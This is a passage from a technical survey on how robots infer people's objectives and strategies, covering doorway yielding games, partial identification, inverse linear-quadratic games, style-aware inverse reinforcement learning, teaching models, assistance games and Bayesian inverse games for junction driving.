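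Now suppose that a robot always goes through a doorway first and a particular person always waits. The person may want to go through but expect the robot to go first. Or they may be waiting for a colleague, which makes going through cost them an extra 5 whatever the robot does. With the costs from the earlier doorway table, the person faces:

| Person's situation and action | Cost if the robot goes | Cost if the robot stops |
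|---|---|---|
| Wants to go through: goes | 10 | 0 |
| Wants to go through: waits | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting for a colleague: goes | 15 | 5 |
| Waiting for a colleague: waits | 2 | 3 |

While the robot keeps going, the person waits, whether they want to go through the doorway or are waiting for a colleague. If the robot stops, someone who wants to go through will go, but someone waiting for a colleague will stay, and nobody will use the doorway. A robot that has always gone first cannot predict which will happen, however many times it has met this person.

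The robot could stop and see what the person does. The driving scenarios cover how to choose actions that distinguish between hypotheses. But a short stop might mislead the robot, because people who expect it to go first may take a moment to believe that it has really stopped. During that moment, they look just like someone waiting for a colleague.

### Reporting a range of answers

Economists often report every answer that fits the data and the assumptions they are willing to make. This is called *partial identification*, and Molinari (2020) reviews it in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. In the review's two-firm model, firm $j$ stays out for a payoff of 0 or enters for a payoff of

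$$x_j \beta_j + \delta_j y_{\text{other}} + \varepsilon_j .$$

The researcher observes $x_j$, which could include the town's population. $y_{\text{other}}$ is 1 if the other firm enters and 0 if it doesn't, and $\delta_j$ is the effect of that competition, which is −4 in the example. The firms know $\varepsilon_j$, but the researcher does not. For some values of $\varepsilon$, either firm could profit alone but not alongside the other. The model then has two equilibria and doesn't specify how often each occurs, so the researcher can make many different payoffs fit the data by adjusting the rule that selects between them.

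Ciliberto and Tamer showed in 2009 how to obtain bounds without knowing that rule. An outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium at all. Let $a$ be the share of towns where only A can make a profit and $b$ the share where only B can. In the remaining towns, either could profit alone. The data then require

$$a \le 0.7 \le 1 - b .$$

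So $a$ can be anything from 0 to 0.7, and $b$ anything from 0 to 0.3. If the regulator bars A, B enters a share $1 - a$ of towns, which is between 30% and 100%. The two explanations above are the ends of this range, and many others lie in between. For example, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$ fit the data if A enters 60% of the towns where either firm could profit.

The range is wide but can still be useful. A regulator who would be satisfied with B in a quarter of the towns can go ahead without knowing which explanation is right. With two firms, these bounds use all the information in the data. Molinari explains that with more firms or actions, the same inequalities can be too loose, and tighter ones may take more computation.

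Another approach is to predict only what all the equilibria have in common. In the example, every town has exactly one firm, whichever explanation is true. But the equivalent prediction at a doorway is that either the person or the robot will go first, which doesn't help the robot decide whether to stop.

### Adding assumptions

A researcher can get a narrower answer by assuming a selection rule. Molinari cites work from 1992 that tried two rules, letting either the firm already in the market or the most profitable firm move first. The choice of rule can change the estimates considerably, and theory and data may both fail to show which is right. The same concern applies to the norm Bansal and colleagues gave their robot arm, under which the agent with the quickest clear path goes first.

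A safer variable is one that affects which equilibrium firms choose but not their payoffs. Suppose that some regions process A's permit applications first and others process B's first, and that the order does not affect profits. If A is alone in 70% of towns in the first group of regions and 20% in the second, then $a$ can be at most 0.2, because A would enter wherever only A could profit. B would therefore enter at least 80% of towns if the regulator barred A.

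A variable that affects only one firm's payoff can help even more. Suppose A never enters towns far from its warehouse. B's decisions in those towns show directly what B does without A, as long as the towns are otherwise similar to the rest. If they are also poorer, the researcher will underestimate how often B would enter other towns if A stayed out.

Researchers can also observe the same players repeatedly and assume that they stick to one equilibrium. This avoids averaging over different equilibria, which can be badly misleading. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, describe a class in which students benefit more from working hard if their classmates do too. The same payoffs produce equilibria in which roughly 5%, 52% and 94% of students work hard. If half the classes were in the lowest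 equilibrium and half in the highest, the average would be about 50%. A researcher who assumed a single equilibrium would conclude that the typical student was almost indifferent about working hard.

de Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, propose a test for whether data mix several equilibria. It compares different players in related games, such as A in one town and B in the next. Suppose that payoffs are equal and that neighbouring towns always follow the same equilibrium. Then A never enters one town while B enters its neighbour. If payoffs are instead unequal and vary independently from town to town, this happens in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of cases.

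The test relies on that independence. If neighbouring towns have similar payoffs, unequal payoffs can produce the same pattern as a shared equilibrium. A robot that met the same person two days in a row would have a similar problem, since both being in a hurry and a habit of yielding can persist overnight.

### Separating payoffs from the choice of equilibrium

Aguirregabiria and Mira's main result is that, under certain conditions, a researcher can separate hidden differences in payoffs from hidden differences in equilibrium selection. In their model, each player has some private information, such as a cost that its rivals cannot see. This information must be independent across players, and the researcher must know its distribution. The researcher must also observe, for each player, a variable that affects only that player's payoff.

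The argument has three steps:

1. Treat the towns as a mixture of hidden types $\kappa$, each a combination of payoffs and an equilibrium. Within a type, the players' actions are independent, so the probability of seeing actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ is
$$Q(a_1, \dots, a_N) = \sum_\kappa h(\kappa) \prod_{i=1}^N P_i(a_i \mid \kappa).$$
With enough players, this determines how common each type is, $h(\kappa)$, and how each player behaves in it, $P_i$.
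2. Work out the payoffs that would make each type's behaviour optimal, using the variables that affect only one player.
3. Compare the types. If two types have the same payoffs but different behaviour, they differ only in their equilibrium. If their payoffs differ, the hidden difference affects payoffs.

The first step works if there are at least three players and few enough types. With two actions each, three players allow two types and five players allow four, which is enough for two sets of payoffs with two equilibria each.

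The researcher also has to match the types across values of the observed variables, because Step 1 finds them separately for each value and the data don't label them. In one numerical example, mixing up two types changes an estimated payoff from its true value of 6.0 to −15.1. One way to avoid this is to assume that the hidden factor adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the other players do.

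A robot interacting with one person is in a two-player game, and step 1 fails in such games whenever there is more than one hidden type. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that estimating everything jointly can still work in some two-player games, because the restrictions on payoffs help to determine the types. However, this result is local, meaning that it rules out alternatives close to the true values but not ones further away.

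### Costs that fit a known strategy

In the entry game, uncertainty about the equilibrium makes the payoffs uncertain. But even someone who knew every player's strategy exactly might be unable to recover the costs.

Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, show this for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Under suitable conditions, such a game has a unique equilibrium in which each player's action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Given these strategies, player $i$'s cost parameters at time $t$ must satisfy

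$$M^i_t\, \theta^i_t = 0 .$$

The matrix $M^i_t$ depends on the dynamics, the strategies and the costs already found for later times. There are always more unknowns than equations. In Ren and Kamgarpour's three-player example, each player has 4 equations for 13 unknowns at each time step.

As a smaller example, suppose one person walks towards a goal in two steps. Their cost is a weighted sum of the squared distance left after each step and the squared effort of each step.

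| Weight on | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left after step 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Effort of step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance left after step 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Effort of step 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both people halve the remaining distance with each step, so a robot could not tell them apart however long it watched them walk. Now suppose the floor is slippery near the goal, so that the same effort moves them half as far in the second step. Person 1 makes up for this by covering 57% of the distance in the first step, while person 2 covers only 51%.

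Ren and Kamgarpour's algorithm chooses one solution with positive weights. They tested it on three simulated cars at an intersection. Costs estimated from 100 demonstrations reproduced the cars' trajectories with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.47 for 20 demonstrations and 0.07 when the algorithm was given the exact strategies. However, many other costs would reproduce the cars' behaviour equally well.

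*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* extends the method to constraints that all players share, such as a minimum distance between cars. It aims to tell whether a car turned sharply because of where it was going or because it had to avoid another car. Here too, several solutions may fit the data.

The same paper examines how well recovered costs work for a different vehicle. In the intersection simulation, errors in the costs and dynamics of up to 0.075 reduced performance roughly in proportion to their size. Larger errors reduced it disproportionately, and at 0.1 the cars no longer followed the original paths. The paper also proves a bound on the loss that is proportional to the error when errors are small, but the bound's constant grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, so the guarantee is weak for long encounters.

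### Finding the person's optimum without their cost

Some machines, such as an exoskeleton that helps someone walk, only have to find the action that suits the person best and don't have to estimate the person's cost function. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents a method for finding that action directly.

The person chooses an action $h$, and the machine chooses $m$. Both want to minimise the same cost $c(h, m)$, but only the person knows what it is. The machine keeps an estimate $(\hat h, \hat m)$ of the best pair of actions and responds to the person according to

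$$m = L(h - \hat h) + \hat m .$$

In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, $L = 0$, so the machine holds its action at $\hat m$, and the person's response becomes the new $\hat h$. In the other, $L = 1$, so the machine's action moves with the person's, and the value it settles at becomes the new $\hat m$.

Suppose the cost is $\tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac12 m^2$, which is lowest when both actions are 0, and the machine starts with $\hat h = 0$ and $\hat m = 0.6$. When the machine holds still, the person's best action is 0. When it moves with them, $m = h + 0.6$, and the person's best action is $h = -0.3$, which brings the machine's action to 0.3. The next round brings it to 0.15, and the error keeps halving. The person effectively pulls the machine towards the optimum without the machine having to estimate the cost.

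Isa and colleagues tested the method online with 140 participants, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius showed the current cost. The person and the machine each controlled one or two numbers, and in all four combinations the machine's estimates converged towards the optimum within ten rounds. The trials took 200 seconds in total in the simplest version and about 21 minutes when each controlled two numbers. Both times are far longer than most encounters with a pedestrian.

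The method needs a person who responds to each of the machine's rules with their best action, and whose cost stays the same from trial to trial. The experiments used a simple quadratic cost with a single minimum, which the researchers chose and displayed to the participants. Isa and colleagues leave general conditions for convergence to future work. Because the machine never learns the cost, it cannot predict what the person would do without the machine.

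The machine also has no objective of its own. In the doorway game, the person's lowest cost is 0, which occurs when they go and the robot waits. A robot that minimised the person's cost would therefore wait every time, even if it had an urgent delivery.

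## Table tennis and teaching: learning from people who show the same task differently

People often show a robot the same task in different ways. One table-tennis player returns the ball with topspin and another with a slice, although both want it to land on the far side. Here a person's strategy is their personal style or way of teaching, and nobody has to go first or yield. Researchers in this area usually work with rewards instead of costs, so higher values are better.

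### Splitting a reward into task and style

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, assume that a person with style $i$ maximises the sum of a shared reward and a personal one:

$$R^{(i)}(s, a) = R^{(0)}(s, a) + \alpha_i\, \tilde R^{(i)}(s, a).$$

The task reward $R^{(0)}$ is the same for everybody, and $\tilde R^{(i)}$ is the reward for playing in style $i$. The designers choose the weight $\alpha_i$. Each reward is a neural network that takes the state $s$ and action $a$ as input, so nobody has to list features such as paddle angle.

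The method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. For each style, a policy $\pi^{(i)}$ learns to imitate the demonstrations, while a second component, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitations from the real thing. It estimates the probability that a move came from a person as

$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp R^{(i)}(s,a)}{\exp R^{(i)}(s,a) + \pi^{(i)}(a \mid s)}.$$

Training the discriminator raises the reward of moves that people make more often than the imitator does. The imitator then practises to earn more of that reward, and the two steps repeat. The reward networks maximise

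$$\sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\big[\log D_i\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)}}\big[\log(1 - D_i)\big] - \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lvert \tilde R^{(i)} \rvert\big] \Big).$$

The first two terms are high when the discriminator classifies both kinds of move correctly. The last one, the regularisation, penalises large personal rewards.

Without this penalty, the split between task and personal rewards would be arbitrary. If every $\alpha_i$ is 1, you could add 5 to the task reward for a shot and subtract 5 from everyone's personal reward without changing any of the sums. The penalty favours the split with the smallest personal rewards. Suppose three players face a shot equally often, and their sums for it are 8, 9 and 13. The total size of their personal rewards is smallest when the task reward is the median, 9, which leaves personal rewards of −1, 0 and 4. The third player's unusual liking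 for the shot then goes into their personal reward and does not distort the task reward.

The method therefore treats whatever the demonstrators have in common as the task. If every player in the data used topspin, the inferred task would include topspin.

### Pendulum, hopper and table tennis

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated tasks. The first was balancing a pendulum on a cart, with 20 styles such as leaning left or right. The second was moving a one-legged robot forwards by hopping or crawling. The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones.

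| | Pendulum | One-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, with the split | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| Task reward, one reward for all styles | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Style rewards, with the split | 0.779 on average | 0.85 and 0.93 |
| Style rewards, each style learned separately | 0.635 on average | 0.80 and 0.82 |

Learning a single reward for everybody mixed the task with some of the styles, a problem that learning separate task and style rewards largely avoided. But the demonstrators were artificial agents, and the researchers had trained them to maximise a task reward plus a weighted reward for behaving distinctively, which is the structure the method assumes. The results show that the method can recover the two parts when preferences have this structure, but people's preferences may not.

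For the real task, ten participants guided a robot arm by hand to return balls from a feeder. Each used push, slice and topspin strokes, both forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. Its best stroke was topspin, with which it successfully returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for recordings of successful returns and 1.284 after the researchers altered those recordings to look like misses.

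The researchers told the participants which stroke to play and gave the algorithm these labels. The algorithm learned the rewards for each style, but it did not have to infer which style a participant was using.

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for labels. Its method, FLAIR, first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a weighted average of the actions from styles it has already learned. For example, a mixture of topspin and slice looks like a push. If no mixture comes close enough, FLAIR learns a new style from scratch and keeps whichever version fits better.

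In a study, 28 participants each demonstrated their preferred stroke and then rated the robot's versions of it. The best mixture scored 66.9 for the task and 96.6 for matching the person's style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for a stroke learned from scratch.

The same paper casts some doubt on the 2020 method, which performed worse than ordinary adversarial learning without a split on two of three simulated tasks. On a two-legged walking task, the 2020 method scored −74,166, against −30,637 without the split and −7,064 for FLAIR. Each task had only ten demonstrations, so the method may have had too little data per style to learn the split well.

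FLAIR can average styles because a stroke halfway between topspin and slice still returns the ball. Peters and colleagues avoided averaging equilibria, which can lead to a collision.

Demonstrations can also differ for reasons other than taste. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assumes demonstrators differ only in expertise, in which case the robot should copy the best behaviour and discard the rest. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of aggressive and cautious drivers who all obey the same speed limit. Its method groups similar demonstrators, estimates each group's reward weights, and infers the constraints everyone shares.

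### Inferring how someone teaches

Suppose a robot car is following a human driver, who slows down. The driver may be showing the robot that it should slow down too, or inviting it to overtake. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) uses this example to argue that a robot should infer what people are trying to convey together with how they convey it.

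They describe a person's teaching strategy by a parameter $\phi$. If the person takes action $u$ in state $x$, the robot updates its belief $b$ by

$$b^{t+1}(\theta, \phi) \propto b^t(\theta, \phi)\; \pi(u^t \mid x^t, \theta, \phi),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that someone with objective $\theta$ and teaching strategy $\phi$ would take that action. This is the joint posterior again, with $\phi$ in place of the equilibrium $k$.

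In their example, a robot sorts screws into short and long ones, and a person teaches it by pointing at one short screw each time. Some people point near the boundary between short and long, with probability proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 |\theta - u|)$, where $\theta$ is the longest length that counts as short and $u$ is the length of the chosen screw. Others pick any short screw at random, with a small chance of pointing at a long one by mistake. Each short screw has a weight of 0.9 and each long one has a weight of 0.1.

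Suppose there are ten screws, from 1 to 10 centimetres long, and the boundary is either 4 or 8 centimetres. The robot starts by treating all four combinations of boundary and teaching strategy as equally likely. The person then points at the 4-centimetre screw. The probabilities of this action under the four combinations are 0.27, 0.04, 0.21 and 0.12, in the order of the table. The robot divides each by their total to get its belief in that combination. Next, the person points at the 1-centimetre screw.

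| Boundary and teaching strategy | Belief after the 4 cm screw | Belief after the 1 cm screw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, points near the boundary | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 8 cm, points near the boundary | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| 4 cm, points at random | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 8 cm, points at random | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The robot becomes 78% sure that this person points at random, and its confidence in the 4-centimetre boundary rises only from 75% to 81%. A robot that assumed everyone points near the boundary would go from 88% to 98%. Someone pointing near the boundary would be unlikely to choose the 1-centimetre screw, and even less likely if the boundary were at 8 centimetres rather than 4. The second robot can't attribute the choice to random pointing, so it treats it as stronger evidence for 4 centimetres.

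Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people teaching the robot to sort screws. The robot using the joint method made fewer mistakes than one that assumed a single teaching strategy or one that considered both but never updated their probabilities. Even when 90% of people pointed near the boundary but its prior gave the two strategies equal probability, it eventually performed as well as a robot that knew each person's strategy.

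The same idea works when the robot is the teacher. In another simulation, a robot arm reaches for a plate and has to show a person early on that it isn't reaching for the cup. Some people understand an exaggerated path best, and others a direct one. When the robot is uncertain which kind of person is watching, it starts with a slightly exaggerated path, which helps both kinds of people. It then adapts to the person, and after about five steps it teaches as well as a robot that was given the person's learning style from the start.

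### Teaching strategies outside the model

The larger test used a grid of 64 squares, where the robot had to infer how much reward a person attached to different features of a square. The simulated person demonstrated a direction of travel for every square, choosing action $u$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha\,(Q_u + \phi\,\Delta_u)\big).$$

Here $Q_u$ is the total reward from making that move and then acting as well as possible, $\Delta_u$ is how much more reward the next square gives than the current one, and a larger $\alpha$ means fewer mistakes. People favour squares with a high immediate reward if their $\phi$ is positive and a low one if it is negative.

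Losey and O'Malley simulated 100 people for each of nine combinations of $\alpha$ and the number of features. In all nine, a robot that inferred both $\theta$ and $\phi$ lost less reward than robots that fixed $\phi$ at either extreme, −1 or +1. They did not compare it with a robot that fixed $\phi$ at 0, the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning and the middle of the range they simulated, so the advantage over a standard method could be smaller.

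When people made very few mistakes, the robot estimated $\phi$ less accurately, because people with different positive values gave nearly the same demonstrations.

The researchers also replaced a growing share of the demonstrated actions with random ones, which the robot's model did not include. Its estimates of $\phi$ got worse, but it still lost about as little reward as a robot that knew the true $\phi$. This suggests that the robot can tolerate careless teaching, but random errors tend to cancel out over 64 squares. A person who teaches in a systematic way the designers didn't anticipate could mislead the robot much more. The study used only simulated people.

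### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Losey and O'Malley assume that a person's way of teaching stays the same whatever the robot does. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to make their actions informative. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Both see the state $s$ and each other's actions, and both know how likely each $\theta$ is beforehand, but only the human knows its actual value. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward:

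$$\max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the name for this kind of game, and researchers now often call it an *assistance game*. Like the machine in Isa and colleagues' experiments, the robot has no objective of its own.

In the paper's example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1 - \theta$ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If the human ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot starts out considering all values of $\theta$ equally likely. After seeing two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and probably well below it, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human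 makes one of each instead, the items are worth 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A teacher's best behaviour can therefore differ from the best behaviour for someone working alone, which is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the robot is watching.

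### Literal and pedagogic people

A robot usually cannot know whether a person is teaching it or just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They define four players:

- The *literal human* pursues the objective without trying to teach.
- The *literal robot* assumes that the human is literal.
- The *pedagogic human* chooses actions that inform the literal robot.
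- The *pedagogic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic.

Suppose the robot is inferring whether walking on the grass is allowed, and starts with equal probability on both answers. If it is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is. The robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot assigns probability 1, which is too high if the person was just walking somewhere.

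Write $U_{PL}$ for the payoff that a pedagogic human and a literal robot share, and likewise for the other pairings, with the human's letter first. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game where both players have the same payoff,

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}.$$

Each inequality takes one step to prove. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. By definition, the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help either. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

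This makes the literal robot the safer choice in the worst case. It may not be better on average, because the theorem does not establish how much each robot loses by having the wrong model. A pedagogic robot might lose a little with literal people and gain a lot with pedagogic ones.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants. Each participant knew which of three tile colours were safe and moved across the tiles towards a goal. The robot had to infer the safe colours from the participant's path. The experimenters told one group that they would earn points only for their own path, and the other that they would also earn points for how well a learner did after watching it.

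As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. It was more accurate than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly.

One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. So real people must have departed from the model in other ways too, and those departures lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

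Giving the robot a mixture of the two models predicted people's movements much better, but did not improve its guesses about which colours were safe. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. Suppose three people have objective A and six have objective B. Two of the A group take the left path and one takes the middle, while two of the B group take the middle and four take the right. In an accurate model, a third of each group takes the middle path, so a robot that believes A and B are equally common learns nothing about a person's objective from seeing them there. With a less accurate model, in which two thirds of the B group take the middle path, the robot gives B a probability of 2/3, which is correct because two of the three people on that path have objective B.

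In this example, the robot's prior is wrong. If the robot knew that B was twice as common, the accurate model would also give 2/3. An error in one part of the robot's model can offset an error in another, so improving only one part may make its conclusions worse.

### When an action can reveal the goal at once

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot, which they call "pragmatic". They argue that it gives people more control over what happens, and use a block-building task to show why.

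A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

Someone who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. For the tall shape, either place will do, so a literal human chooses between them at random. If the robot's prior probability for "wide" is $b$, then a literal robot that sees a block at the side updates it to

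$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ this is only 1/3, so the robot adds a block on top and builds the tall shape. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again builds the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, the person cannot get the wide shape.

A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape places their block on top, because that move fits only the tall shape. A pedagogic robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean that the person wants the wide shape, so it responds correctly to both moves. Signalling this way takes the person no extra effort, since the tall shape needs the same two blocks in either order.

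Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution in every game where each goal has its own best signal and signalling carries no penalty. Finding that solution takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. Assistance games in general are far harder to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn later.

The block task also shows what the robot loses if people are literal. With $b = 0.2$, the average scores for the four pairings are:

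| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The scores follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. Each robot loses 0.4 when it is wrong about the person, so the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic. People could also learn how the robot interprets their actions, and then they could always get the shape they want.

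They might not discover this by themselves. In the theory, the pedagogic human prefers to place the block on top because a literal robot would sometimes misread a block at the side. This preference is worth 0.44 points if the imagined robot is quite erratic (noise parameter $\beta^R = 1$), but only 0.0025 points if it is nearly optimal ($\beta^R = 10$), a difference few people would notice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation, without human participants.

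In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested an assistance game with people. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the player has in mind. They trained the assistant with a model of the player that combines imitation of real players with planning. This model predicted people's actions far better than models that only maximised reward.

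Players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a block that the assistant had placed wrongly, the assistant often removed the others like it. Learning a model of people from data worked well enough to be useful here, although it does not guarantee correct inferences.

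### Styles, signals and equilibria

Changing the robot's behaviour would distinguish the different meanings of "strategy". A player who enjoys topspin will keep using it whatever the robot does, because the style is part of what they want. Chen and colleagues' personal reward, like social value orientation, makes a personal trait part of the objective. By contrast, a pedestrian who waits because they expect the robot to go first may walk on as soon as it stops, even though their objective hasn't changed.

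People may teach out of habit or in a way that depends on how the robot interprets them. Those who point at random short screws may do so out of habit, as Losey and O'Malley assume. But a block on top signals "tall" only if the robot understands it that way. The signal and its interpretation therefore form an equilibrium, and the person may stop signalling if the robot ignores the signal.

Such games can also have several equilibria. Suppose that a red or a blue block is an equally good first step toward either of two goals. The human could use red to signal one goal and blue the other, or the reverse, and a robot that expects the wrong code would misread every signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this problem to future work and compute the best pair of policies for players who can agree on a code beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the literal human's preferences to choose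 the code, but here a literal human has no preference between red and blue, so their algorithm would report that it cannot solve the game, even though either code would work perfectly if both players used it.

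## A left turn and a shared crossing: learning distributions over objectives and strategies

Losey and O'Malley's robot could list every combination of screw length and teaching strategy and update its belief in each one. A robot car can't list every destination, because a driver could be heading almost anywhere on a map. Two recent methods instead train neural networks on recorded interactions. One learns a distribution over what a driver wants, and the other learns a distribution over what each person will do.

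### Before the driver commits

A robot car is about to cross a junction, and an oncoming driver may go straight or turn left across its path. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, designed a method for this situation, and Jain and colleagues extended it in 2026. The robot knows everything about the driver's cost except the goal position $g$, which plays the part of $\theta$. Over the next 15 time steps, each car $i$ minimises

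$$J_i = \sum_t \lVert p_{i,t} - g_i \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert u_{i,t} \rVert^2 + 400\,\max(0,\, d_{\min} - \lVert p_{i,t} - p_{j,t} \rVert)^3 ,$$

where $p$ is a car's position, $u$ contains its acceleration and steering angle, and $j$ is the other car.

Until the driver starts to turn, both goals lead to almost the same movement. Suppose the observed movement is 2% more likely if the goal is "straight" than if it is "left". A maximum-likelihood method, like those in the highway case, returns only "straight". If drivers choose the two directions equally often, the correct probabilities are 50.5% for "straight" and 49.5% for "left", so the robot should be ready to stop.

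The problem is worse with a continuous range of goals. Liu and colleagues plotted the likelihood of different goal positions and found a large region where it was nearly the same, so the estimate was close to arbitrary. In their example, the maximum-likelihood method placed the goal straight ahead of the driver, and the robot sped into the junction. By the time the estimate moved to the left, the robot could no longer avoid a collision.

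### A game solver inside an autoencoder

An exact calculation would require a prior over goals, which nobody has, and would require solving a game for every possible goal. The researchers approximate it with a *variational autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses data into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the data from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over those numbers.

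Here the decoder has a game solver attached to its end, and training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder takes the last 15 positions and headings of both cars. It outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over 16 numbers, the *latent variable* $z$, which has no physical meaning.
2. The computer draws a value of $z$, and the decoder turns it into a goal $\theta$.
3. The solver computes an equilibrium of the game with that goal, which gives a trajectory for each car.
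4. The computer compares these trajectories with the recorded ones and adjusts both networks.

The adjustments increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's output and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is high when the solver's trajectories match the recording. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the standard Gaussian.

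An example with a single latent number $z$ shows how the two terms balance. Suppose the decoder turns every negative $z$ into "left" and every positive $z$ into "straight". If the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian, the two goals are equally likely and the penalty is 0. If it outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, "straight" has a probability of 98% and the penalty is 0.82. The second output scores higher only if "straight" fits the recording at least 5.6 times as well as "left", so training favours a narrow belief only when the movement supports it. Because the decoder splits the values of $z$ at zero, a Gaussian with one peak can represent a belief divided between two goals.

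Training the networks doesn't require labels for the drivers' goals. The solver treats the decoder's output as a goal, so the decoder can reproduce the recorded trajectories only by producing goals that would lead to them. This relies on the designers having specified the rest of the game correctly. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that an observed equilibrium generally doesn't identify a game's true parameters, even if the equilibrium is unique. Goals are relatively easy to identify because a car eventually heads for its goal.

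Training also produces the missing prior. Sampling $z$ from the standard Gaussian and passing the samples through the decoder gives the range of goals that drivers in the data had.

Liu and colleagues trained the networks for 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters, cut into 34,600 overlapping windows. While driving, the robot updates its belief by running the encoder once and decoding 1,000 draws of $z$, which takes about 7 milliseconds. Unlike the particle filter in Peters's thesis, this update doesn't need the solver, but the robot still solves a game afterwards to plan its own movement.

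### Collisions at the junction

The main test compared five ways of using the robot's observations in 1,500 simulated encounters. The table gives the collision rates when the driver turned left. A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the driver's goal.

| What the robot plans with | Driver reaches the junction first | Robot reaches the junction first |
|---|---|---|
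| The whole learned distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, from a random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
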